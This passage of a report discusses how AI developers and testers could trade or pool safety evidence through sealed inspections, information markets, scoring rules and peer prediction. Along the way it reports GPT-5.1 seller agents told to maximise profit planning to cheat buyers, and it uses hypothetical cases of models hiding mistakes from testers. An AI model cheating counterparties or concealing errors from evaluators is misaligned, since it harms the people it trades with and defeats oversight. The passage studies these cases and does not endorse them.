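*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) treats forgetting as a commitment device, a way to make a promise believable by removing the option to break it. Schlegel and Sun imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and lets others see that someone has taken it. In one example, a spy offers the KGB a list of American agents. The KGB pays an intermediary and then reads the list. If it doesn't want the list, it must take the pill to get its money back.

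C could buy A's evidence in the same order. It would deposit 6 with a third party before its agent read anything, and the third party would return the money only on proof of deletion. A buyer that read the evidence, declined to buy it and kept the information would lose its deposit.

The same device can limit resale. A could let C's agent use the evidence for one purpose, such as correcting a particular test, and then erase it. C would have a better test but no copy of the evidence to pass on to tester D. This protects the price A can charge, but it also keeps the evidence from D, so an exchange should use this arrangement only for evidence that A would otherwise not share at all.

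Forgetting can even benefit the party that forgets. Suppose a seller meets the same customer on two days, and the most the customer would pay each day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A seller that remembers a first-day purchase will charge more on the second day. The customer expects this and is less willing to buy on the first day, so the seller earns 0.45 on average over the two days. A seller that provably forgets charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 on average over the two days. If A's sales agent forgot what C had paid for earlier evidence, C would have less reason to hide how much it needs the next set.

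All of this works only if no other copy exists. The imaginary pill erases the only copy, the one in a person's memory, but proof that one machine deleted the evidence doesn't rule out a backup on another. A therefore still has to trust that the hardware and the program made it impossible for the evidence to leave the session.

### Agents that buy a second opinion

An agent can read everything a seller shows it and still be misled by what the seller leaves out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example in which a buyer starts by believing an event has a 10 per cent chance. One fact raises the chance to 40 per cent, and a second lowers it to 20.

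Suppose the event is an attack on C's systems, which C could prevent with a repair that costs 3 and avoids 10 of damage. The repair is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 30 per cent. If C learns only the first fact, it will make the repair, and the fact will appear to be worth 1, which is the 4 of expected damage avoided minus the 3 spent. If C learns both facts, it will do nothing, just as it would have done with neither, so it would pay nothing for the pair. A seller who knows both facts will therefore offer only the first.

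Their remedy is to let the agent go back to the market before it decides. It posts a second question, asking what it should know about the offer, and another seller can earn money by supplying the missing fact. The agent can seek advice about that fact too, up to a fixed number of levels.

The buyer has to keep any information it buys while judging an offer. In another example from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, a buyer is choosing between rice, raw legumes and boiled legumes. The boiled legumes are the healthiest. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. A buyer who used the second fact only to judge the first, and then forgot it, would choose rice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before seeing any offers, an ideally rational buyer expects to do at least as well with their procedure as with any other that forbids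 it to act on information it hasn't paid for. They have also built a working server for such a market.

C must trust that someone else knows the missing fact and has a reason to sell it. If only A has run the test, there may be no second opinion. Each adviser must also see A's offer before commenting on it, so A must trust more agents to forget it.

A related mechanism for training AI models rewards each piece of information by how much it improves the final decision, after any rebuttals. Under this mechanism, nobody will make a true claim that is cheap to challenge but costs 100 to defend, and a market could have the same problem. C could reduce that risk by paying for some defences when a challenge looks weak.

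### When the seller knows more than the buyer can check

A buyer that reads a whole safety evaluation may still be unable to tell whether the seller ran the thorough test the model needed or a cheaper one. Economists call such products credence goods, and car repairs are a familiar example. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies how GPT-5.1 agents trade credence goods.

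Four sellers competed for four buyers. Each buyer had a small problem or a big one, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap treatment solved small problems, and an expensive one solved both. A solution was worth 10 to the buyer, who could instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6. Sellers could cheat by giving too little treatment, giving too much, or charging for the expensive treatment and providing the cheap one.

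The researchers varied the sellers' instructions and the market's rules. Under one rule, buyers could verify which treatment they had received. Under another, sellers were liable, meaning that they had to solve the problem. In markets that ran only once, buyers took part as follows:

| Sellers' instructions | No rule | Verifiable treatment | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated goal | None | All | All |
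| Maximise own profit | None | None | All |
| Be fair to both sides | None | None | All |
| Maximise the joint gain | Almost all | All | All |

Liability led buyers to take part whatever the sellers' goals were. Some sellers still overcharged, but that only moved money from buyers to sellers. Instructions had more effect on honesty. Sellers with no stated goal, or that pursued their own profit, planned to cheat whenever they could, while those told to care about fairness or the joint gain rarely did. The sellers that maximised the joint gain charged so little that they lost money.

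When the same agents traded for 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers entered the market, but the selfish sellers kept cheating. The buyers looked at the price and ignored the incentives it gave the seller. Letting buyers recognise individual sellers didn't reliably help. With profit-seeking sellers, it cut the buyers' total earnings from $160 to $55, less than the roughly $102 they could have had by staying out. With sellers that had no stated goal, it raised the buyers' earnings from $103 to $184.

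Rules that work for people may therefore fail for agents. In an earlier experiment with human participants who could not recognise individual sellers, making treatment verifiable raised the market's gains from 13 to 34 per cent of what was possible. With GPT-5.1 sellers that had no stated goal, it lowered them from 47 to 9 per cent. The agent results come from one model and one style of instruction, so the exact figures may not carry over to others.

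Liability looks like the safest starting point for an exchange of AI evidence. A could leave a deposit and forfeit it if a second tester finds a flaw that A's evaluation should have caught. C shouldn't rely on A to give its agent generous instructions, since A would bear the cost. Protected hardware could at least prove which instructions the agent had.

### A sells a hazard finding to B

A sale between rivals is harder because the information can help the buyer compete against the seller. Suppose A has discovered that a common training shortcut teaches models to hide their mistakes from testers. B may be using the shortcut and would pay 8 to know. A would lose 3 if B found out. Any price between 3 and 8 would leave both better off. If A would lose 10 instead, no price would benefit both, and B's agent should leave without B learning the finding.

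In practice B learns something from the refusal itself. Say B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the finding concerns its own methods. Its agent buys nine times in ten if it does, and one time in ten if it doesn't. A refusal then lowers B's estimate to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 4.5 per cent

so B gets most of the reassurance it wanted for nothing. A can charge a fee for the inspection, whatever the outcome. The hardware could also turn half of all acceptances into refusals at random, which would leave B's estimate at about 20 per cent after a refusal but would lose half of the useful sales. Prices reveal something too, since a high one suggests an important finding. A standard price for each category of finding, fixed before the inspection, would give away less.

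Information also leaks from B to A. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, gave a buyer's agent a written description of its customer and found that a seller could use the conversation to infer almost exactly what the customer would pay. They argue that better instructions cannot stop this, because the leak comes from the description itself. B should therefore give its agent technical conditions and a spending limit, and leave out its plans. If the agent buys, A can still guess that B has been using the shortcut.

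A might also invent the finding. An attestation proves which program ran, but not that the data it read were true, and an agent in a sealed session has few ways to investigate. The best defence is to let B's agent repeat A's test on a small model inside the session. If that would cost too much, either tester C could sign A's records when A first produces them, or a third party could hold the payment until someone other than B has reproduced the result, as with a prize.

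The finding here, "the shortcut teaches models to hide mistakes", is also short enough to remember. Deleting the documents would not protect it if the agent could include that sentence in its report, so the hardware should let out only "buy" or "decline", at a fixed time. Even those answers can reveal too much if B can repeat the inspection. B could instruct its agent to decline whenever the finding concerns a certain method. Each visit would then answer one yes-or-no question, and 20 visits could distinguish about a million possibilities. A should allow one inspection per finding and approve the agent's program beforehand. If B starts with only two or three possibilities in mind, a single answer may be enough to identify the finding, and A would do better to ask for payment in advance.

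Whoever runs the hardware may learn things that give it an advantage over both A and B. An operator with physical access might read the finding. Even an honest operator can see which developers are negotiating, how often and for how long, and could learn which of them are worried, so a cloud company that also builds frontier models would be a poor choice of operator. *TEE Anchor* notes that a tightly guarded data centre resists physical attacks better, and proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they run, but A and B would still have to trust those organisations. Splitting the secret among hosts with different owners, in different countries, would make it harder for any one company or government to read it. If the finding is too valuable to entrust to those hosts, A should put only part of it into the session.

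## Exchange beliefs and reward honest ones

Some evidence is too sensitive to show even to an agent that will forget it, but the institution that holds it may still be able to share its conclusions. A could tell C that it sees an 80 per cent chance that its model can cause serious harm, without sharing the test records. METR did much the same in October 2026, when it published its estimate of Anthropic's pace without the redacted evidence. A law or contract may also forbid an institution to share its data but not its conclusions, and sometimes the recipient couldn't use the data. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which one party can learn from scans and another from doctors' notes, but neither can work with both.

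A very precise probability can reveal the evidence behind it. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a 1982 paper by the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, gives the example of two people who each roll a die in private and estimate the chance that they rolled the same number. With fair dice, both say one in six whatever they rolled. If the dice are slightly uneven, each number gives a slightly different answer, and someone who says 17.0 per cent has in effect revealed that they rolled a six. An answer rounded to the nearest 5 per cent would reveal nothing about the roll, so A should round its figures too.

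### What two reports of 80 per cent add up to

Suppose everyone initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that attackers can get past a model's safeguards. A and a foreign tester, D, then each tell C that they now think the chance is 80 per cent. The reports are easiest to combine as odds. A probability of 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1, and 80 per cent is 4 to 1, so each report multiplies the odds by 4.

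- If A and D ran separate tests with unrelated errors, C should multiply twice. The odds become 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent.
- If they looked at the same test, C should multiply once and stay at 80 per cent.

Suppose C thinks these two cases are equally likely, and that each test is right 80 per cent of the time. The probability of two worrying reports is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.72 if the safeguards are weak, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.12 if they are sound. After seeing both reports, C should put the probability that the safeguards are weak at 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.12), or about 86 per cent.

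The answer also depends on where the forecasters began:

| Everyone's starting probability | Two reports of 80%, separate evidence | Two reports of 80%, same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.5% | 80% |
| 50% | 94% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the bottom row neither report contains any news. A simple average would give 80 per cent in every case, and C would miss the strongest warning in the table. A probability is therefore of little use to C unless it comes with several other facts:

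- **The exact claim**, with a date and a rule for deciding whether it came true. A and D may mean different things by "get past the safeguards".
- **The starting probability**, before the evidence in question.
- **The origin of the evidence.** A list of which tests A relied on, without their results, is enough to reveal an overlap.
- **Any reports it already includes.** If D raised its estimate after hearing A's, C would otherwise count A's evidence twice.
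- **The date of the estimate and the version of the model.**
- **The forecaster's stake** in whatever C decides.

### How two institutions reach agreement

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot "agree to disagree" about how probable a claim is if they start from the same probabilities (a common prior), revise them correctly as they learn, and have common knowledge of each other's current probability for the claim. Common knowledge means that both know these probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* that their probabilities must then be equal even if neither has any idea what evidence the other has.

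Aumann's theorem describes where the two end up, and *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes how they can get there, by taking turns announcing their current probabilities and revising them after each announcement. In a small example, A and C investigate an incident with nine equally likely explanations, numbered 1 to 9. In explanations 3 and 4, the model deceived its testers. A's logs can only narrow the explanation down to 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and C's tests can only narrow it down to 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows how the other's evidence divides the possibilities. The true explanation is number 1.

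1. A knows that the answer is 1, 2 or 3, and announces a 1/3 chance of deception.
2. C knows that the answer is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and announces 1/2.
3. A learns nothing new from this and says 1/3 again.
4. C can now rule out explanation 4. If it were true, A would have started with 4, 5 and 6. C's answer of 1/2 would have eliminated 5 and 6, and A would have become certain. C moves to 1/3, and they agree.

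A's second announcement was the same as its first, yet it changed C's mind, because C worked out what A must have seen rather than splitting the difference. Aaronson concludes from this kind of reasoning that if Bob says 5 per cent and Alice replies 90, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 per cent on average. Most people would expect a small concession.

The process always ends if the number of possibilities is finite, but it can look stuck for a long time. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that both sides can repeat the same conflicting figures for any number of rounds before suddenly agreeing. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives a case in which the two announce 1/4 four times in a row and then both move to 3/4. It also proves that almost any sequence of opinions could begin a perfectly rational conversation, as long as each side accepts the other's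 claims of certainty. C therefore can't judge from the figures alone whether A is reasoning well, and shouldn't stop an exchange just because the first few figures match.

### Agreement that leaves evidence unused

An exchange of beliefs sometimes ends without using all the evidence. Suppose A knows which of two safety filters protects its model, and C knows which one a group of attackers has learned to defeat. The model is exposed if these are the same filter. All four combinations are equally likely, so A and C each put the chance of exposure at 50 per cent, and repeating those estimates would never change them. If each named the filter it knows about, both would know whether the model is exposed.

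*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) shows that this problem does not arise in a broad class of cases. If the institutions' pieces of evidence are independent once the truth is known, as with separate tests whose errors are unrelated, then institutions that nearly agree have used nearly all their evidence. The filter example does not meet this condition, because once C knows that the model is exposed, it can work out from its own information exactly which filter A uses.

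Agreeing too soon can make decisions much worse. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) constructed cases in which two parties agree immediately but decide badly. When a ten-bit message would be enough for a perfect decision, agreement in these cases can yield as little as 1/32 of the benefit. They propose that each party instead report which broad categories its evidence falls into, and give an efficient way to find useful categories. The message may be much longer than the shortest possible one, but its length doesn't grow with the amount of evidence. The method assumes that both parties want the same outcome, which A and C often don't.

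### Working without perfect reasoners

Aumann's theorem requires a common prior, honest reports, correct reasoning and common knowledge. Later work relaxes some of these requirements more successfully than others.

**Common knowledge** can be approximate. Suppose two parties share a prior, and each is at least 95 per cent sure of the other's figure, at least 95 per cent sure that the other is that sure, and so on. Their figures then cannot differ by more than 5 percentage points, a result restated in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025). *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves similar limits for a different measure of how close the parties are to common knowledge.

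Reaching approximate agreement need not take a long conversation. Aaronson showed that the number of messages needed depends on how close and how reliable the agreement must be, not on how much each side knows. Two-bit messages are enough, so A can take part without revealing its exact figures.

**A common prior and perfect reasoning** can give way to a requirement that an institution can check against its own record. A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, ask for a little more: A's forecasts must also be right on average among the cases in which C has just named a particular figure. If C meets the same condition, the two come within ε of each other in all but a fraction δ of cases, after at most

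1 / (ε²δ)

rounds. To come within 10 percentage points nine times out of ten, that is 1 / (0.1² × 0.1) = 1,000 rounds at worst. The limit falls to 100 if they exchange recommended actions, such as "release" or "test further", and will accept an action worth up to 0.1 less than the best on a scale from 0 to 1. But they must then agree on how good each outcome would be. The method extends to larger groups, and only one central member has to be calibrated with everybody else. C could play that part for a dozen developers.

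Calibration alone doesn't ensure that the parties use all their evidence. In *Collaborative Prediction*, the parties still exchange only forecasts, but under an extra condition they do at least as well as the best of a chosen set of models trained on their combined data. The condition is that whenever predictions from the combined data would beat a constant guess, predictions from at least one party's own data must also beat it, if only slightly. The two filters fail this condition too.

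Honesty is the hardest requirement to relax. If a developer always understated its risks, outcomes would eventually show that its forecasts were badly calibrated on questions that come up every week. Catastrophic risks may never produce enough outcomes to show this, so C may want to pay for honest forecasts directly.

### Why the logarithmic rule rewards honesty

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability it stated and what then happened. Suppose the shared forecast for a claim stands at 50 per cent and A changes it to q. Under the logarithmic rule with stake b, A receives

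b × ln(q / 0.5) if the claim turns out true

b × ln((1 − q) / 0.5) if it turns out false

where ln is the natural logarithm. A negative result means that A pays. If A really believes the probability is p, its expected reward changes with q at the rate

b × [p / q − (1 − p) / (1 − q)]

This is positive when q is below p, zero when they are equal and negative when q is above p. A therefore expects to earn most by stating exactly what it believes. If it believes 80 per cent, its options look like this:

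| What A states | A's expected reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.101b |
| 80% | 0.193b |
| 95% | 0.053b |

Exaggerating its confidence lowers A's average reward more than understating it does here, because a confident mistake brings a very large penalty. The calculation assumes that A cares only about its average reward. A cautious institution would move its answer towards 50 per cent to reduce the possible loss.

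### When silence is worth more

The rule makes honesty better than lying, but A can also decline to forecast, and a leading developer may have a lot to lose by revealing what it knows. Suppose silence is worth 10 to A. It will state its belief of 80 per cent only if 0.193b is more than 10, so b must exceed about 52. The sponsor's largest loss is b × ln 2, or about 36, which it pays if someone moves the forecast to certainty and is right. The less sure A is, the more its forecast costs:

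| A's belief | Stake needed to outbid silence worth 10 | Sponsor's largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,997 | 1,384 |
| 60% | 497 | 344 |
| 80% | 52 | 36 |
| 95% | 20 | 14 |

A's expected reward for moving a forecast away from 50 per cent is at most b × ln 2, which is also the most the sponsor can lose. A sponsor therefore cannot pay A enough to reveal its belief if staying silent is worth more to A than the sponsor is prepared to lose. If A thought that keeping a rival in the dark was worth $1 billion, C would have to risk at least that much, and about $3.6 billion if A's belief was 80 per cent.

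Rewarding warnings about rare disasters costs even more. Suppose the shared forecast of a catastrophe is 1 per cent and A believes the probability is 5 per cent. A can expect to earn 0.041b by raising the forecast, so b has to be about 242 for A to expect a gain of about 10. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on automated markets, gives the sponsor's loss as b × ln(closing probability / opening probability), where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the forecast opens at 1 per cent and the catastrophe happens, the sponsor could lose as much as 242 × ln 100, or about 1,115, and would have to pay it just after the catastrophe.

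Forecasting rewards therefore suit questions on which people gain little by staying silent, such as whether a second tester will reproduce a published result. They can also encourage contributions from people who know something relevant but have no lead to protect, including academics and former staff who are free to speak.

### A market with an automatic dealer

In 2003 the economist Robin Hanson showed how many forecasters can share one reward. Anyone may change the current probability at any time. As *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) explains, a trader who does so pays whatever the scoring rule awards the old forecast and receives whatever it awards the new one. If A moves the forecast from 50 to 80 per cent, C moves it to 90, and the claim proves true, they earn

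b × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + b × ln(0.9 / 0.8) = b × ln(0.9 / 0.5)

The total is the same as if one forecaster had gone straight from 50 to 90. The sponsor's largest loss therefore stays at b × ln 2 no matter how many people trade. With N possible outcomes that start out equally likely, the largest loss is b × ln N, as *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) notes.

To traders, this can look like an ordinary market with a computer program as the dealer. The program sells shares that pay 1 if the claim is true, and raises the price as people buy. With b at 52, A would pay a total of 48 for about 72 shares to push the price from 0.50 to 0.80. A then gains 24 if the claim is true and loses 48 if it is false, the same as under the scoring rule. Because the program always quotes a price, A can trade even when nobody else wants to.

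Whether traders reveal what they know at once depends on how their information fits together. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, use the weather to explain the difference. A barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes, since each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Temperature and dew point are complements. Neither says much about rain on its own, but rain is likely when the two are close together. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that a trader's average reward under the logarithmic rule equals the amount of information it adds to what the market already knows, multiplied here by b. That makes it possible to compare trading first with trading second:

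| A's and C's information | Reward for revealing it first | Reward for revealing it second |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests of one danger, each right 80% of the time | 0.193b | 0.126b |
| The two halves of the filter puzzle | 0 | 0.693b |

With separate tests, both A and C want to go first. With the filters, each wants to wait for the other, because whoever supplies the last piece of information collects the whole reward. Chen and Waggoner found that this holds generally. When information consists of strong substitutes, traders rush to reveal it in every equilibrium, and when it consists of strong complements, they delay as long as they can. They also found that a sponsor cannot always design a scoring rule that makes the traders' information act as substitutes.

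Delay would be dangerous if the market concerned a flaw that attackers might find. C should use markets for questions that several institutions can answer separately, and gather complementary evidence another way, such as through a common fund. Dishonesty is also a risk, since *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) found that under the logarithmic rule, honesty is often not the best strategy for traders who think ahead. Honest trading is an equilibrium, though, when the tests are separate and their errors are unrelated.

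### Forecasts that drive decisions

So far we have assumed that A cares about the forecast only because of the reward. But if C acts on the forecast, A also cares about what C does. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony indoors if rain is likely, and who relies on a weather forecaster related to the owner of the banquet hall.

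Suppose C will delay a release if the forecast chance of a serious flaw is above 50 per cent. A delay would cost A 10, and b is 52. If A believes the chance is 60 per cent but reports 49, its expected reward falls by only about 1.3, and it avoids the delay. With these numbers, A gains by understating any belief between 50 and about 79 per cent. The stake is therefore large enough to get A to report a forecast but too small to make A report honestly.

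Boutilier's remedy is to compensate the forecaster for its stake in the decision. If C pays A 10 whenever it orders a delay, only the score affects A's payoff, so A will tell the truth. But C has to know how large the stake is. If C pays 7 when a delay costs A 10, A still gains by understating beliefs between 50 and about 66 per cent. A regulator might also find it hard to defend paying a company to hold back a dangerous product.

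Another difficulty is that if C asks what would happen under each option, it will observe only the one it chooses. If A forecasts disaster after a release and C then delays, nobody can ever score that forecast, so scoring gives A no reason to be honest. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the known solution, which is to choose partly at random so that every option has some chance of being chosen. C would then sometimes have to release a model that was forecast to be dangerous. An example in *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) illustrates that traders also face extreme risks when an option is very unlikely to be chosen. C would do better to ask about something its decision doesn't affect, such as whether an independent team can get past the safeguards in a sealed test.

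A may also be able to cause the outcome it forecast, a problem that *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models. If A has bet that no developer will report an incident before June, it has an extra reason not to report its own. C should bar anyone who can determine a market's outcome, whether by acting or by keeping quiet, from betting in that market.

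### Questions that nobody will settle in public

A scoring rule needs a known outcome, which some questions never have. If C blocks a release, for example, nobody will find out what the model would have done. Peer prediction works without an outcome because it rewards each forecaster by comparing its report with another forecaster's.

Paying testers simply for matching answers doesn't work. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and each test is right 80 per cent of the time. If A's test indicates danger, A's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 10 to 31 per cent, and it sees a 38 per cent chance that C's test will indicate danger too. A is therefore more likely to match C by saying "safe", so the payment discourages the warning that C needs.

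Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a better method in 2005. The sponsor treats A's report as a forecast of C's report. If A says "danger", the sponsor forecasts a 38 per cent chance that C will say "danger", and if A says "safe", it forecasts a 22 per cent chance. It scores the forecast with the logarithmic rule. If A has seen a worrying test and expects C to be honest, 38 per cent is A's true forecast, so A does best by reporting honestly.

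*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) describes two weaknesses of the method. To calculate figures like 38 and 22 per cent, the sponsor has to know the forecasters' common prior. The forecasters can also often earn more by coordinating on a false answer. Suppose each tester in the example gets a fee of 10 plus 10 times its logarithmic score. Each earns about 4.4 on average if both are honest, but about 7.6 if both always say "safe", and neither gains by answering differently while the other keeps saying "safe".

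Newer methods compare answers across many questions. In an example from *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019), hospitals label medical images, and each hospital earns more when its labels share more information with another hospital's. Under this rule, testers who always said "safe" would earn nothing, because a constant answer contains no information. But Kong and Schoenebeck proved that, for a large class of methods, honest answers can never earn strictly more than certain schemes in which everyone swaps the labels, saying "safe" to mean "danger". Testers could also coordinate on something easy to see, such as which company made each model, so that their answers share plenty of information that has nothing to do with safety.

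People also may not respond to the payments as the theory predicts. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which participants told the truth more often for a fixed payment than for peer-prediction rewards.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) combines peer prediction with a market. Forecasters take turns revising a shared probability, and after each turn the market has a fixed chance of closing, say one in ten. The last forecaster has seen every earlier forecast, so the sponsor uses its answer in place of the truth and scores the others against it. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead, because they could influence the final answer too easily. If everyone repeats the opening forecast, nobody earns a reward for improving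 it.

Honesty is an equilibrium of this market only if many informed forecasters take part, share a prior and have separate evidence. Only about a dozen institutions can test frontier models well, and several of them may rely on the same tests or on the developer's own account. If they share an error, it would carry through to the final forecast, and the market would reward them for it.

### The Gaia Network

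The Gaia Network is a proposal to exchange beliefs continuously through linked statistical models. Its designers compare it to the World Wide Web, with models of particular parts of the world in place of pages. In one of their examples, a plant geneticist estimates how much a new strain of maize improves yields:

1. The geneticist labels each quantity in the model with an entry from a shared vocabulary, so that other people's models can recognise it.
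2. The network collects other studies' estimates of the same quantities and combines them into a weighted average, which the geneticist uses as a starting point.
3. The geneticist adds the results of the new experiment and publishes the revised estimates. The raw data stay private.
4. Models that use these quantities, such as a forecast of global food supply, update in turn.

Each participant chooses its own weights, so two participants can get different averages from the same studies. The designers expect the weights to converge as evidence builds up about which sources are reliable. Contributors earn credit according to how much they reduce "free energy", roughly the mismatch between a model and the evidence available to it. The designers also want the network to estimate whether an AI system's planned actions are safe.

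Much of this does not exist yet. In 2023 the company Digital Gaia built a prototype called Fangorn, in which each model represented a plot of land and shared estimates with its peers. It worked with farming and conservation projects in Colombia, but the company lacked the money to make it ready for general use. The prototype left out both the system of credit and prices and the models of whom to trust. The designers have not developed ways to detect collusion. They expect that they can, but call this a research bet. They leave for later work how to make the calculations private and secure, and how to include neural networks, whose internal quantities have no clear labels. Their argument that the network will converge on the truth is informal.

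A, B and C would most need the parts that are missing. If two studies drew on the same data, a weighted average could count that data twice, just as C might with two reports of 80 per cent. The trust models would have to detect this. Each recipient also calculates credit from its own model without waiting for an outcome, so participants who share a mistaken belief could reward one another for confirming it. The designers accept that joining would bring little advantage while the network has few members, and one of them favours building separate useful applications first and linking them later. An exchange among governing institutions could start with the two simplest elements, a shared vocabulary for claims and a permanent dated record of every estimate. C could then see whether D raised its figure before or after hearing from A.

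## Choose how much to disclose, and to whom

Prizes, sealed inspections and scoring rules give A more reason to share, but A still has to decide how much to say and who should hear it. For someone who decides alone, more information can't hurt. Suppose C thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a system has a flaw that will cause 10 of damage, and a repair costs 3. With no further information, C leaves the system alone and expects to lose 2. A free and perfect test would let C make the repair only when the flaw is real, which cuts the expected loss to 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If the test were useless, C could ignore it and still expect to lose only 2. The statistician David Blackwell proved the general result in 1953, assuming that the decision-maker understands the information and uses it well.

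A group has no such guarantee, because others may act differently once they know what C has learned, or merely that C could have learned it.

### When the power to reveal does harm

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table shows each side's payoff.

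| Attacker's choice | Against a strong defender | Against a weak defender |
|---|---|---|
| **Major** | Defender gets 0, attacker −2 | Defender gets −10, attacker 3 |
| **Minor** | Defender gets 2, attacker 1 | Defender gets 2, attacker 2 |
| **None** | Defender gets 3, attacker 2 | Defender gets 3, attacker 0 |

An attacker who can't tell the two apart expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none, so it chooses the minor attack. The defender gets 2 either way.

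Now add an AI that knows the defender's strength, can prove it in public and always acts in the defender's interest. If the defender is strong, the AI reveals this, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. But the attacker knows that the AI would have spoken up for a strong defender, so it takes silence as proof of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to

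0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−10) = −3.5

If the AI could commit to staying silent before learning the defender's strength, the attacker would learn nothing from its silence and the defender would get 2 again.

The example shows that such harm can happen, but not how often. With the same payoffs, an uninformed attacker prefers the minor attack only when between 25 and 67 per cent of defenders are strong. If only 20 per cent are strong, it launches a major attack on everyone, and the defenders' average payoff is −8. Revealing which defenders are strong then raises the average to −7.4, because it spares them the major attack and leaves the weak no worse off.

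Advising the defender in private doesn't always solve the problem. In another game that Mattsson and colleagues describe, the defender can choose to guess a hidden fact but loses a lot if it guesses wrong. Without advice, the defender declines to guess and gets a payoff of 3. With a private adviser, it always guesses correctly, but the attacker expects this and changes its own move, which leaves the defender with 2.

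C could cause the first kind of harm by checking which hospitals have repaired a flaw and publishing a list of those that have. Attackers would then know to try the unlisted hospitals first. C could publish only the total, but each hospital that had repaired the flaw would gain by advertising its own result, so the hospitals would also have to agree beforehand not to.

### What AI agents did with more detail

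Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, a study led from Stanford, tested how disclosure affects bargaining between AI agents. Ten models each played against copies of themselves in three settings, with instructions to maximise their own gains:

- **Trade.** Two agents exchanged two kinds of goods, with up to eight messages to agree on a deal.
- **Bargaining.** A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a price for one item.
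- **Double auction.** Three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. The rules paired the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and a pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

At the lowest level of disclosure, agents knew only their own values or costs. At the coarse level they also learned how the others' values or costs ranked or, in bargaining, whether any price would suit both sides. At the full level they saw the exact figures. Moving from coarse to full disclosure had very different effects:

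| Setting | Model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, share of possible gains | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Trade, share of possible gains | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Bargaining, from 0 (no deal) to 1 (even split) | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

In the auctions, the right buyers and sellers still found each other. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the pairs could have produced more than 99 per cent of the possible gains. Trades failed because agents that knew the other side's limit pushed the price towards it. Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer. If neither knows the other's figure, the seller might ask 60 and the buyer offer 75, and they trade. If both know, the seller might ask 90 and the buyer offer 50, so they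 don't trade and lose a gain of 60.

Exact figures helped in trade when agents had been missing good exchanges. Claude Sonnet 5 had a lot of room to improve, while GPT-6 Sol was already close to the maximum and made more counteroffers that raised its own share at the expense of the total. With ten goods instead of two, good exchanges were harder to find, and full disclosure beat coarse disclosure for nine of the ten models. Full information also gave nearly ideal results when a mediator used it to propose deals that maximised the total gain.

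These were small games with exact, known values, and the researchers chose markets with particular features. The margins of error don't cover how much a model's behaviour varies between runs of the same prompt. More importantly, nobody in these games could use the information to prevent harm, so the results are weak evidence about whether A should tell software makers about a flaw.

They are more relevant to bargaining over terms. In the earlier example, A would lose 3 by selling a finding to B, and B would pay up to 8. An exchange could keep both figures private and tell their agents only that an acceptable price exists. But even in bargaining, full disclosure improved the results of seven out of ten models when they had six messages, so the exchange should test the agents it will use.

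### Insurance that early news destroys

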